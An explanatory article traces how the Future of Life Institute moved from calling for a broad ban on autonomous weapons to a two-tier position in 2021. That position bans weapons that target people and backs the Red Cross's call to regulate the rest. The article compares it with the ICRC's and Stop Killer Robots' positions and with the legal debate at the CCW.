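# The Future of Life Institute's Two-Tier Position on Autonomous Weapons, around 2021

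## What are autonomous weapons, and what had FLI asked for before 2021?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Governments have discussed whether to ban or regulate such weapons since 2014, mostly at United Nations meetings in Geneva. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks, has campaigned on the question since 2015. In 2021 it asked governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and it backed the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s recommendation to regulate the rest. Diplomats call this combination of prohibition and regulation a two-tier approach. Before 2021, FLI had simply asked for a ban.

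### How an autonomous weapon finds its target

A landmine is the clearest example. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, uses it in *Target profiles*, an August 2019 discussion paper. A typical anti-personnel mine contains a spring and explodes when something heavier than about 10 kilograms presses on it. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kilograms. The soldier who lays the mine does not know who or what will set it off, or when. The weight threshold is the mine's target profile, meaning the pattern of sensor data that the weapon treats as a target. Other weapons use patterns such as the heat shape of an armoured vehicle, the sound of a ship, or the radar signature of an incoming missile.

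A profile rarely matches the user's intended targets exactly. An enemy soldier can exert ten kilograms of pressure, but so can a child or a goat. Moyes points out that a very narrow profile will miss some real targets, while a crude one will include unintended targets and so requires tighter control over where the weapon operates.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon under the definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), even if it navigates by itself. Its operator watches a video feed, picks a target and decides to fire at that place and moment. Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon is autonomous if a sensor reading, rather than a person, triggers the particular strike, whether or not the weapon uses artificial intelligence.

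Some autonomous weapons already exist. The ICRC includes mines, some loitering munitions (which circle an area until they find something to attack) and the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Apart from mines, armed forces mostly use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and with an operator who can intervene. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned for a ban, describes a more worrying weapon, the Kargu-2. This Turkish multicopter is the size of a dinner plate and carries about three pounds of explosive. Russell cites a 2021 UN report according to which Kargus hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.

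### The law and the forum

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to all of these weapons. Its principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected at that moment. A civilian truck, unlike a tank, is a military objective only while it carries troops or does some other military job. The law also forbids indiscriminate weapons, which are those that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The people who plan or decide on an attack must also take precautions to spare civilians.

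Each rule requires somebody to judge a particular attack in its circumstances. That is difficult when the weapon's user does not know which object will trigger it. The ICRC answers that when commanders activate the weapon, they must judge every strike it could make across the area and period of its operation. They can only do this if they keep the area, the period and the types of target within strict limits. Much of the disagreement between governments is about whether existing law is enough to secure those limits or whether states need a new treaty. Russell reports that the American and Russian governments have maintained that a ban is unnecessary.

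They have had this argument mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the convention contains general provisions, and its five protocols prohibit or restrict particular weapons. One protocol, adopted in 1995, banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them, so campaigners against autonomous weapons like to cite it. Any state party can propose a further protocol. The convention had 128 states parties in November 2026, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

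The parties hold a Review Conference every five years, which can set a mandate to negotiate a new protocol. On autonomous weapons, they began with informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In December 2016, the Fifth Review Conference created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which states negotiate texts. By the end of 2019, the group had agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles.

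All of this is decided by consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) explains that consensus is weaker than unanimity because it requires only that no state formally objects, so a state may join a decision while disliking parts of it. But a single objection blocks a decision, so critics speak of a de facto veto. A United Nations record of the Second Review Conference, held in 2001, contains a statement that the parties had never taken a decision by vote. In November 2026, Russia refused to accept "negotiate" in the final report of the Seventh Review Conference, and the other states settled for "elaborate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

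When a treaty is blocked in one forum, its supporters can take it to another. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the text of the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman relate that the treaty's supporters then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

### The letters and the pledge, 2015 to 2018

FLI entered the debate by hosting an open letter from AI and robotics researchers and checking its signatures. The letter's organisers announced the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at a large AI conference on 28 July that year. By Russell's count, 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed it.

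The signatories gave the example of an armed quadcopter that can search for and kill people who meet certain criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because humans make all the targeting decisions for those. They worried mainly about an arms race. They argued that autonomous weapons need no rare or costly raw materials, so once one major power pushed ahead, every significant military power could mass-produce them and they would soon reach the black market. They predicted that the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and warned that they would suit assassins and anyone who wanted to kill the members of one ethnic group.

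The last sentence called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The signatories did not address this demand to any particular government or body. The word "offensive" appears to exempt defensive systems such as anti-missile guns. "Meaningful human control" is a standard for how much human judgement must govern a use of force, and what it requires was disputed then and still is. The sentence does not limit the ban to weapons that target people, so the ban would also have covered an autonomous weapon sent to hunt tanks.

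In August 2017, founders of robotics and AI companies addressed the second letter to the states parties of the CCW. IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* counted 116 founders from 26 countries. The new GGE was due to meet for the first time that week, but the UN had cancelled the meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions. *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) urged the states to redouble their efforts at the next meeting, in November, and asked them to find ways to prevent an arms race and protect civilians from misuse of the weapons.

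The letter does not contain the word "ban", but the accompanying press release said the group wanted an international ban on the weapons' use. Fortune (2017) called the letter "more circumspect" than the release. The softer wording may have made it easier for companies to sign, though the organisers did not give this as a reason. FLI also paid for *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny killer drones, made by Russell and a film company. It premiered at the CCW meeting that November.

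With the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), FLI turned to the people who might build the weapons. The organisations and individuals who signed promised to take no part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support anyone who did. They said they were making the promise because strong international rules were lacking, and they called on governments to create "norms, regulations and laws" against these weapons. All three measures were meant to work against the same class of weapon, and the signatories proposed nothing for any other class, so "regulations" here was not an early version of the second tier. The pledge also added the principle that nobody should ever delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine.

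In a statement to a CCW meeting in August 2018, FLI read out the 2015 letter and a passage from the 2017 letter, and mentioned the pledge. It then asked states to begin negotiations toward a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that the states joining it must follow. The meeting ended without conclusions.

By then, some people close to FLI were looking at narrower options. In late 2019 Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. According to Russell, who took part, the group considered a ban that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. This would have ruled out small anti-personnel weapons but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles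 below 400 grams. Russell thought such a deal would be better than nothing, but feared it would amount to accepting that machines may decide whom to kill.

### The position paper of June 2020

The letters and the pledge were for other people to sign. FLI stated its own position at length on 5 June 2020, in Taylor Jones's paper *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*. Jones (2020) wrote that the ideal outcome for humanity was a legally binding treaty that banned these weapons and included a critical mass of the countries leading in AI. The treaty should preferably have an enforcement mechanism, though Jones thought the Biological Weapons Convention had done more good than harm without one.

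Part of the reasoning concerned AI in general. Jones argued that if states could not agree to keep humans responsible for killing, they were unlikely to agree to keep humans responsible for subtler uses of AI in courts or hospitals. And if they could not prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons, they had little hope of preventing a reckless race toward artificial general intelligence.

FLI has since edited this page. A copy from November 2025, titled *FLI's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, uses the word "lethal" throughout. By August 2026 FLI had removed the word from the title and the text but left the date at the top as June 2020. The older wording is probably the original, and removing "lethal" makes a large difference to how one passage reads.

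That passage concerns uses of AI that FLI found acceptable, among them missile defence and support for human decisions. Jones explained that these were no cause for concern because they "either have a non-human target (i.e. incoming missile)" or keep a human in control. In the older copy, they therefore do not count as *lethal* autonomous weapons. That is reasonable, and Russell likewise calls anti-missile systems "autonomous but not lethal". The edited copy does not count them as autonomous weapons at all, although a ship's gun that picks out and fires at missiles by itself is one by the ICRC's definition and almost anyone else's.

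With "lethal" restored, the definition excludes weapons whose targets are not human and weapons over which a human keeps meaningful control. FLI therefore wanted to ban only weapons that engage people without such control. The ban was to be "outright" and "legally enforceable", but it covered much less than those words suggest. FLI would openly limit the ban to weapons that target humans in 2021, but that limit had already appeared in 2020, in an explanation of why missile defence was exempt.

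The line was blurry. An incoming missile is an easy case because nobody is aboard, but Jones did not say how to treat an autonomous weapon that attacks crewed tanks. Its target is an object, which suggests an exemption, but it will also kill people without a human deciding to kill them, which was FLI's central moral objection.

Jones proposed no rules for weapons that do not target people, such as limits on where or how long they may operate, or a duty to supervise them. This fits Jones's concern that small groups could use swarms of cheap drones for mass killing, or pick out victims by age or ethnicity, since those weapons target people. But Jones also warned that no training data can approximate the confusion of war, and that autonomous systems on opposing sides could escalate a conflict faster than humans could step in. Two navies could escalate a conflict this way by accident, even with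 weapons that fire only at missiles and ships. FLI's own reasoning therefore gave it a case for regulating such weapons, which it had not yet made in 2020.

The CCW had discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 but had agreed on little more than guiding principles, which Jones attributed partly to the requirement that no one object. According to the paper, the CCW would probably achieve "incremental progress" at best, and a new protocol securing meaningful human control was unlikely. FLI therefore wanted urgent action to stigmatise the weapons. It also wanted to extend the discussion to other forums, with AI researchers, companies and security experts taking part alongside the military.

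FLI was also willing to support measures short of a ban. States could set a required level of human control in national law, or agree on one outside the CCW. They could also agree on how the law of war already limits autonomy, much as they had done for private military companies in the Montreux process. Jones also mentioned political declarations and weapons reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon is lawful. Some of these measures, especially the reviews, could have covered anti-missile guns and other weapons that FLI had exempted. Jones recommended them not for that purpose but to keep humans in control for the time being and to build the political will for an eventual ban.

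## What did FLI propose in 2021, and why draw the line at human targets?

Several times in 2021, FLI called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, in its own words and with its own reasons. It took the second tier, regulation of all other autonomous weapons, from the ICRC and wrote very little about it. FLI seems not to have written a new position paper that year. Its position appears in a newsletter, a magazine article, an open letter, some web pages and a film.

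### From May to November

The ICRC published its position on autonomous weapons in May 2021. FLI first responded on 31 May in *FLI May 2021 Newsletter*, where its communications director, Georgiana Gilgallon (2021), quoted without comment the ICRC's view that states should expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons. Gilgallon did not mention that the ICRC also wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to limit all the others.

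Human targets came up two weeks later, when IEEE Spectrum published *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Exist; They Must Be Banned* on 16 June. Russell, Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Emilia Javorsky wrote the article on FLI's behalf. *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), from Russell's research group, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, records its publication. According to the technology site Gadgets 360, the four demanded a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons against humans and said that the ICRC agreed with them. The ICRC did support this prohibition, but it was also asking for much more.

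FLI next organised a letter from leading German AI researchers (Gilgallon, 2021, *FLI November 2021 Newsletter*). It appeared in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung on 1 November, while German parties were negotiating a coalition government. The researchers urged politicians to initiate a treaty on "autonomous weapons that target humans", as the Future of Life Institute (2021) put it when introducing its English translation of the letter.

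The coalition agreement disappointed FLI. The parties rejected lethal autonomous weapons "completely removed from human control" but did not promise to work for a binding treaty. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of European policy, responded with two German campaigners in a joint statement, *New German “Traffic Light Coalition” Ambivalent About Legally Binding Action* (Küchenmeister, Brakel and Pletsch, 2021). It included the text that the German branch of Stop Killer Robots had wanted in the agreement, which combined a binding ban on autonomous weapons that "operate unpredictably and can select and engage human targets" with further binding instruments for weapons that select and engage targets without human control. This appears to be the fullest account of a second tier in anything FLI put out that year, though the German campaign had drafted it. The wording was also loose, because the "and",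 read literally, would limit the ban to weapons that are both unpredictable and aimed at people, while the ICRC wanted to ban each kind.

On 30 November, shortly before the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, FLI released *if human: kill()*, a sequel to *Slaughterbots* in which armies, and any other group that wants to, use autonomous weapons to kill chosen people or populations. In the press release, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), FLI called a binding prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people "a central tenet" of the ICRC's position, and agreed with the ICRC that it was time for binding rules in a new treaty. FLI endorsed the ICRC's second tier only by reference, because it did not describe any limits on weapons that attack objects. It left that to the ICRC's Maya Brehm, whom it invited to a panel on the film, as Will Jones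 (2021) announced in *Special Newsletter*.

FLI's vocabulary may partly explain the silence. *An introduction to the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which FLI published on the same day as the film, defined these weapons as systems that use AI to "identify, select, and kill human targets without human intervention". A gun that fires at missiles is not a lethal autonomous weapon by that definition, so FLI had no name for most of what the second tier would regulate.

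Even so, the endorsement marked a change. In October 2020, FLI had written in *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons* that AI defences against autonomous weapons would need no human control, because their target would be another weapon. The ICRC wants a human to supervise such systems wherever feasible. These positions conflict, but FLI does not appear to have announced that it had changed its mind.

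FLI has since become more explicit. On its current page, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, it asks for a ban on autonomous weapons "which target humans, which are highly unpredictable, or which function beyond meaningful human control". Any one of these is enough, so the ban would now cover an anti-tank weapon that nobody could predict or control. FLI wants states to regulate the others "alongside the Red Cross". But the same page still describes autonomous weapons in general as weapons that kill human targets, which, taken strictly, would put them all under the ban and leave none to regulate. FLI's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) avoids this problem with a definition that covers any target. Its one line on the second tier proposes limits on when and where states may use all the other systems.

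### Why human targets?

FLI's first reason is moral. Taylor Jones (2021) wrote in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped* that algorithms cannot understand the value of a human life, and so should never have the power to decide who lives and who dies. This argument does not depend on how well the weapons work. Jones also worried that courts would struggle to hold anyone responsible for a machine's unforeseeable actions, though they could convict a commander who used such a weapon with criminal intent.

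Most of the other reasons concern scale. An army that buys twice as many guns must also find twice as many soldiers to fire them, but one person could activate a swarm of hundreds or thousands of small drones. Jones argued that this makes the drones potential weapons of mass destruction, and that they are cheap. They are also safe to transport and hard to detect. In an interview that Gilgallon quoted, Russell singled out anti-personnel weapons because of scale, saying that a million of them would fit in a single truck. They can be small because it takes little explosive to kill a person. The warhead of a Javelin anti-tank missile weighs about 20 pounds, according to a press report that FLI reproduced, which is several times the Kargu-2's charge.

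Cheap weapons spread, and Jones, like the signatories of the 2015 letter, expected a black market to supply them to terrorists, dictators and warlords. Facial recognition or other biometric data would let these users pick out victims by their apparent age, sex, ethnicity or religious dress. Gilgallon pointed to a drone attack that month on Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, who survived. Gilgallon argued that a more autonomous drone would probably have killed him and made it harder to hold anyone accountable. That is a guess, but the attack showed that people willing to attempt an assassination could already get small armed drones.

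These reasons hardly apply to missile defence. The target is not a person, so neither the moral objection nor the danger of selective killing arises. A ship's anti-missile gun is also large and expensive, so a warlord planning ethnic cleansing would have little use for it. Many of the autonomous weapons now in service are fixed in place, according to the ICRC.

Two of the dangers Jones described do not depend on whether the target is a person. Jones cited a wargame by RAND, an American research organisation, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and warned that machine-learning systems are hard to predict in battle. Automated ships and missile batteries that misread each other could start a war as easily as anti-personnel drones, and perhaps more easily. These were FLI's best arguments for the second tier, but Jones used them to support a ban on lethal autonomous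 weapons.

The last reason concerns AI itself. The Future of Life Institute had argued in 2020 that letting machines decide to kill would set a precedent for less obvious uses of AI. Javorsky, who led FLI's work on autonomous weapons, made a more hopeful version of the argument when the film came out. Javorsky said that people think of biology as a science that cures diseases partly because states banned biological weapons, and that a rule that AI must never decide to kill people could do the same for AI. The comparison is hard to test, but it explains why FLI wanted a line the public could understand, which a schedule of limits on radar-hunting missiles would not provide.

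Paul Scharre, an American analyst of military autonomy, had already criticised the scenario of mass killing. Mind Matters (2018) quoted his response to the first *Slaughterbots* film. Scharre accepted that the technology existed but thought the film's other premises ranged from questionable to fanciful: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence existed, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could mount large coordinated attacks. In 2021 FLI answered such critics by saying that slaughterbots had since appeared on the battlefield. That does not address Scharre's objections about mass production, defences and terrorists' abilities.

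### Objections to the line

The law of war allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants. The ICRC's legal paper of October 2025 gives the fullest explanation of why a weapon might still be forbidden because its targets are people. The ICRC argues that a combatant can become a protected person within seconds, and that only the context reveals it. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. The United States and Canada take a white flag to mean that the enemy wants to talk, while France and Belgium take it to mean surrender. A soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy line to get help.

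Civilians raise similar problems. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base is a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is to make money. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon would have to settle such questions in advance, about people they have not seen. The ICRC therefore finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using these weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that using large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender might breach the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors.

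This is an argument about risk. The ICRC does not say that existing law already forbids every anti-personnel autonomous weapon, which is one reason to want a treaty. Such a rule has precedents. Most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 but kept anti-vehicle mines, and the ban on blinding lasers left armies free to use lasers against equipment. Both bans were adopted even though soldiers were lawful targets.

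A rule about human targets also doesn't cover people inside targeted objects. An autonomous weapon that destroys a tank will usually kill the crew, and no human will have chosen that tank. The ICRC would allow this within limits, because a tank, unlike a truck that happens to carry troops, will still be a military objective when the weapon strikes. A sensor is also less likely to confuse a tank with a vehicle full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC's second tier would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

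That is a good legal answer, but it does not reconcile the line with FLI's moral principle. If an algorithm must not decide who dies, it is hard to see why people inside armoured vehicles should be an exception. *Why support a ban on Autonomous weapons?* (Taylor Jones, October 2021) drew the red line around human control of "the decision to take a life", which would seem to protect a tank's crew as well. Drawing it at human targets makes more sense as a way to prevent mass killing, because nobody can wipe out an ethnic group by destroying tanks.

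A more practical problem is that an army could buy a robot for use against tanks and later use software to switch it to people. FLI itself publicised an example in *Real-Life Technologies that Prove Autonomous Weapons are Already Here*. The Jaeger-C is a small wheeled robot that an Australian company had agreed to supply to the country's army for demonstrations in 2022. In "Chariot" mode it attacks people, probably with a machine gun. In "Goliath" mode it drives at a vehicle at up to 50 miles per hour and explodes.

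The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons "designed or used" to target humans, so switching a robot to human targets would be illegal even if buying it was not. Enforcing the ban would still require detecting the switch, and an inspector cannot tell which target profile a robot's software contains by looking at it. Testing how much weight sets off a mine is possible by comparison. The minimum weight and payload that Russell and others discussed at Tegmark's house in 2019 would also have been easier to check.

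In response to doubts that a treaty would work, FLI argued that treaties can influence even states that don't join them. In the diplomats' guide, it gave the example of the United States, Russia and China, which have not ratified the landmine treaty but have adopted policies to limit anti-personnel mines. It also argued that a treaty could stop autonomous weapons from spreading to armed groups within a region. The ICRC is less optimistic about the landmine precedent because, although mine casualties have fallen greatly, military powers are reluctant to give up mines before their potential enemies do.

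Finally, a precise machine might spare civilians whom a frightened or angry soldier would kill. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, some ethicists expect machines that can reliably follow ethical principles to fight more ethically than people. FLI's guide included among its "myths" the claim that autonomous weapons will lead to fewer civilian deaths. FLI replied that one person could cause mass destruction with them, and cited the RAND wargame again. This does not quite address the claim, because a weapon could spare civilians in an ordinary attack and still be dangerous in the wrong hands or in a crisis.

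FLI conceded that more sophisticated weapons might comply better with the law, perhaps after a long period of unlawful attacks. But it argued that a system that is better at telling people apart is also a better tool for genocide and assassination. If machines learned to recognise surrender and injury reliably, the ICRC's case against anti-personnel weapons would weaken, while FLI's concern about deliberate misuse would, if anything, grow.

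### The claim about Libya

FLI's 2021 campaign also rested on the factual claim that autonomous weapons had already hunted people. According to Gadgets 360, the June article called the use of Kargu-2 drones in Libya in 2020 the first documented use of a lethal autonomous weapon and said that the red line had now been crossed. In November FLI wrote of an airstrike by weapons with "no known humans 'in the loop'". Brakel went further and said that the UN had "confirmed the use of autonomous weapons in Libya".

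The source was a March 2021 report by a panel of experts that the UN Security Council had set up. The panel called the weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems and wrote that their programming let them attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", a phrase that Futurism and others quoted. That describes how the weapons were set up, but it does not establish that a particular Kargu selected and attacked a person without an operator, let alone that it killed anyone. Sobotta, in lecture slides on the case, also calls it unclear whether people died in fully autonomous attacks. FLI pointed out that investigators had recovered one of the drones. "Confirmed" was still too strong, because investigators can learn from a wreck what a drone was able to do but might not learn what it did on the day.

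FLI was more careful in a 2024 guide for diplomats, which said that there were reports of autonomous weapons in recent conflicts but that "independently verified accounts are limited". Elsewhere in the guide, FLI said plainly that such weapons exist and quoted the journal Nature as saying that AI-guided ones were already in use. Russell had written much the same in Issues in Science and Technology in 2022. These statements are compatible, since a weapon can be in use without anyone outside the army being able to prove what it did. They also do not separate attacks on people from attacks on vehicles and radars, the distinction that matters for FLI's proposed ban.

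The ICRC distinguishes between human targets and objects, and in 2025 it said that autonomous weapons were currently used against objects rather than people. In August 2026, its president and the UN Secretary-General warned in a joint appeal published by the ICRC that the world was "dangerously close" to the autonomous targeting of humans. FLI had written five years earlier that the world had already crossed that line. Fortune (2026) reported that neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed any use of such weapons on the battlefield.

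The disagreement affects the case for a treaty. According to the June 2021 paper, the chance for a preemptive ban had passed. The ICRC thinks a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed them, and it cites exploding bullets and blinding lasers as weapons that states gave up in time. The claim about Libya made FLI's campaign more urgent, but it also meant that FLI could no longer argue for banning the weapons before they were developed.

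## How did FLI's position compare with those of the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots?

By the summer of 2021, FLI, the ICRC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots all wanted states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of about 180 non-governmental organisations. Unlike FLI, the ICRC and the campaign had also worked out what to do about all other autonomous weapons.

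### The ICRC's recommendation

Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, presented its position to diplomats at an online briefing on 12 May 2021. The ICRC had asked for international limits on autonomous weapons since 2015, but had left open whether states should put them into law, policy standards or shared practice. Now it wanted new legally binding rules. The ICRC (2021) recommended that states:

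1. prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose design or manner of use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects;
2. prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons";
3. regulate all other autonomous weapons through a combination of limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, along with requirements for effective human supervision and timely intervention and deactivation.

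The ICRC put no figures on these limits. It suggested confining the weapons to targets that are military by nature and to places without civilians, but it offered both as examples, using the words "such as". In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Maurer told the diplomats that it was up to states to determine the specific content of any new rules.

These three recommendations form two tiers because diplomats group the rules by whether they prohibit a weapon or regulate it. The upper tier contains both prohibitions, for weapons that no precaution could make acceptable, and the lower tier contains the regulations, for weapons that are acceptable under conditions. Moyes (2021) used the phrase "two-tier structure" in this sense in *Drawing bold moral lines against autonomy in weapon systems*, an editorial written for the campaign that August.

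The term "two-tier" does not specify which weapons would be banned and which only regulated. A government can support two tiers and still put anti-personnel weapons in the lower one. FLI itself has described the approach without the ban on human targets. Its web page *Solutions*, from 2024 or later, explains "two-tier" as a ban on systems with unpredictable effects and regulation of the others. Yet the same page's summary of the ICRC's position lists "No human targets" first, where the ICRC had put unpredictable weapons.

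The ICRC gave its reasons in a background paper. It accepted that every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable, because the user does not know exactly what it will strike. But if users cannot reasonably anticipate what will trigger a strike, they cannot limit the weapon's effects, and nobody can explain afterwards why it hit a particular person. The ICRC thinks existing law forbids such weapons as indiscriminate, and that a treaty would make clearer which weapons these are. Machine learning worried the ICRC because people may not understand how the software recognises a target, and because the software may change what it treats as a target during use.

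The ICRC supported its proposed ban on targeting people with an ethical argument as well as its legal one about surrender and injury. Someone who may lawfully kill can still decide not to, and a machine process removes that chance of restraint. The ICRC called the result "death by algorithm". It also admitted that people who share this concern do not always say whether it rules out all autonomous weapons, those that endanger people, or only those that target people directly. It chose the last and narrowest option because it found the concern most acute there. On this reasoning, targeting people differs only in degree from targeting a tank with a crew inside, which is easier to defend than an absolute principle with an unexplained exception.

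The ICRC argued for regulating the rest because circumstances can change between launch and strike. Maurer asked the diplomats to imagine a weapon whose sensor responds to civilian buses because they are shaped like troop transporters. It starts striking every bus over a wide area, and the user cannot turn it off. The ICRC modelled its four kinds of limit on how armed forces already use missile-defence guns and similar weapons, and it feared that they would abandon these practices. Many remote-controlled weapons can already find and track targets, so a software upgrade or a change of doctrine would let them fire by themselves. Sentry guns at some borders already select human targets but wait for a person to authorise the shot, and manufacturers have offered versions that fire without this authorisation.

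In the background paper, the ICRC also answers the claim that machines will obey the law better than soldiers do. It considers this the wrong comparison, because humans fight the war in either case. The choice is whether they use weapons against targets they have chosen or against targets they have not specifically chosen. This is a fair point about who is responsible, but it does not show that the second practice will kill more civilians.

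In a footnote, the ICRC cited FLI's open letters of 2015 and 2017 as evidence that leading figures in technology shared its ethical concerns. It summarised the letters as calling for "prohibitions and regulations". This overstated what they called for, since the 2015 signatories had asked only for a ban and those of 2017 had used neither "prohibitions" nor "regulations". The footnote shows that the ICRC found the signatures useful, but it is weak evidence that FLI influenced the ICRC's recommendation.

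### How Stop Killer Robots came to want two bans

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London on 23 April 2013 with a simpler demand. Its *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on weapons able to select and attack targets without any human intervention. By March 2019 the campaign had refined this demand. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Options for Future Work* (2019), which Mary Wareham delivered to a CCW meeting on the campaign's behalf, called for a treaty prohibiting weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". This implied that some autonomous weapons might be acceptable, but the campaign still needed rules for them.

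Article 36, a founding member of the campaign, supplied much of what was missing. Moyes's 2019 paper on target profiles shifted attention from how sophisticated a weapon is to what triggers it, which made it possible to ask whether a particular sensor pattern represents a person. In November 2019, Maya Brehm, who later worked for the ICRC, argued for a ban in Article 36's *Targeting people*.

Brehm started with the danger of killing the wrong people. In "signature strikes", drone operators attack groups of men whose identities they do not know but who show characteristics associated with terrorism. Humans still make the decisions in these strikes, but critics object that the characteristics do not match the law's categories. An autonomous weapon would have the same problem, with no human making the decision.

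Brehm argued that an army would not solve the problem by clearing everyone out of the area first, because anyone found inside would then have to show that they were not a target, whereas the law requires the attacker to show that they are. Brehm thought better sensors would not solve it either, because applying the law takes judgement as well as computation. Even a strike on the right person would be wrong if nobody had considered that person at the time and found a reason to kill them. This last argument is the strongest basis for an absolute ban, because it would still apply to a perfectly accurate weapon.

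Brehm also disagreed with a German army paper of October 2019, which had suggested that a ban on lethal anti-personnel systems would be enough. Brehm thought this too narrow because weapons aimed at objects raise many of the same concerns and can kill people inside or near their targets. FLI's June 2020 position, which exempted weapons aimed at non-human targets and set no rules for them, was close to the one Brehm had criticised.

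The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was slower to commit to both bans. In its *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), also from November, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch wrote that a treaty "should" ban weapons that by their nature lack meaningful human control, but only that it "could" ban those that target people. Docherty credited Moyes's paper for the second idea. By 29 June 2021, the campaign had told states in its *Statement to the informal discussions on autonomous weapon systems* (2021) that it believed both bans were necessary.

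Article 36 had therefore proposed a ban on targeting people about eighteen months before the ICRC did, and FLI's paper came between the two, in June 2020. But the ICRC had already suggested, in a 2018 report on ethics that Brehm quoted, that concerns about human dignity and responsibility might rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

In 2021, Stop Killer Robots promoted a scheme set out in *Regulating Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a campaign leaflet by Article 36. The scheme starts with a very broad category, covering every system that applies force based on sensor inputs when no person has set the specific time and place. States would ban systems that target people, whether or not those systems are lethal, and systems that nobody can effectively control. They would regulate the rest through "positive obligations", which are duties to do something, such as controlling where and for how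 long a weapon operates.

Stop Killer Robots also wanted a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Docherty intended this duty to close loopholes and to cover police as well as armies. The ICRC's recommendation includes no equivalent duty.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) says that a weapon targets people if its target profile is "intended to represent people", by weight, heat, movement or biometric features. The campaign wanted to ban such weapons even under meaningful human control. A weapon that attacks vehicles would not necessarily fall under the ban, even if there were people inside. The ban therefore depends on what the sensor is meant to detect rather than on who is killed, which makes it clearer than anything FLI wrote at the time.

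### Where the three differed

| | FLI in 2021 | ICRC | Stop Killer Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Weapons that use AI to select and kill people; others only through its support for the ICRC | All weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention | All weapons that apply force on the basis of sensor inputs, in policing as well as war |
| Prohibitions | Weapons that target people | Unpredictable weapons; weapons designed or used against people | Weapons that target people; weapons that nobody can meaningfully control |
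| Regulation of the rest | Endorsed the ICRC's call for binding rules without describing the limits | Limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situation; human supervision | Duties to understand the weapon and its surroundings, and to control its use |
| Leading reasons | Mass killing, proliferation and the moral line against machines deciding to kill | The law of war, civilian protection and ethics | Human dignity and "digital dehumanisation" |
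| Forum | A new treaty; pressed for action at the CCW in December 2021 | The CCW, and any other effective initiative by states | The CCW if it agreed to negotiate, otherwise elsewhere |

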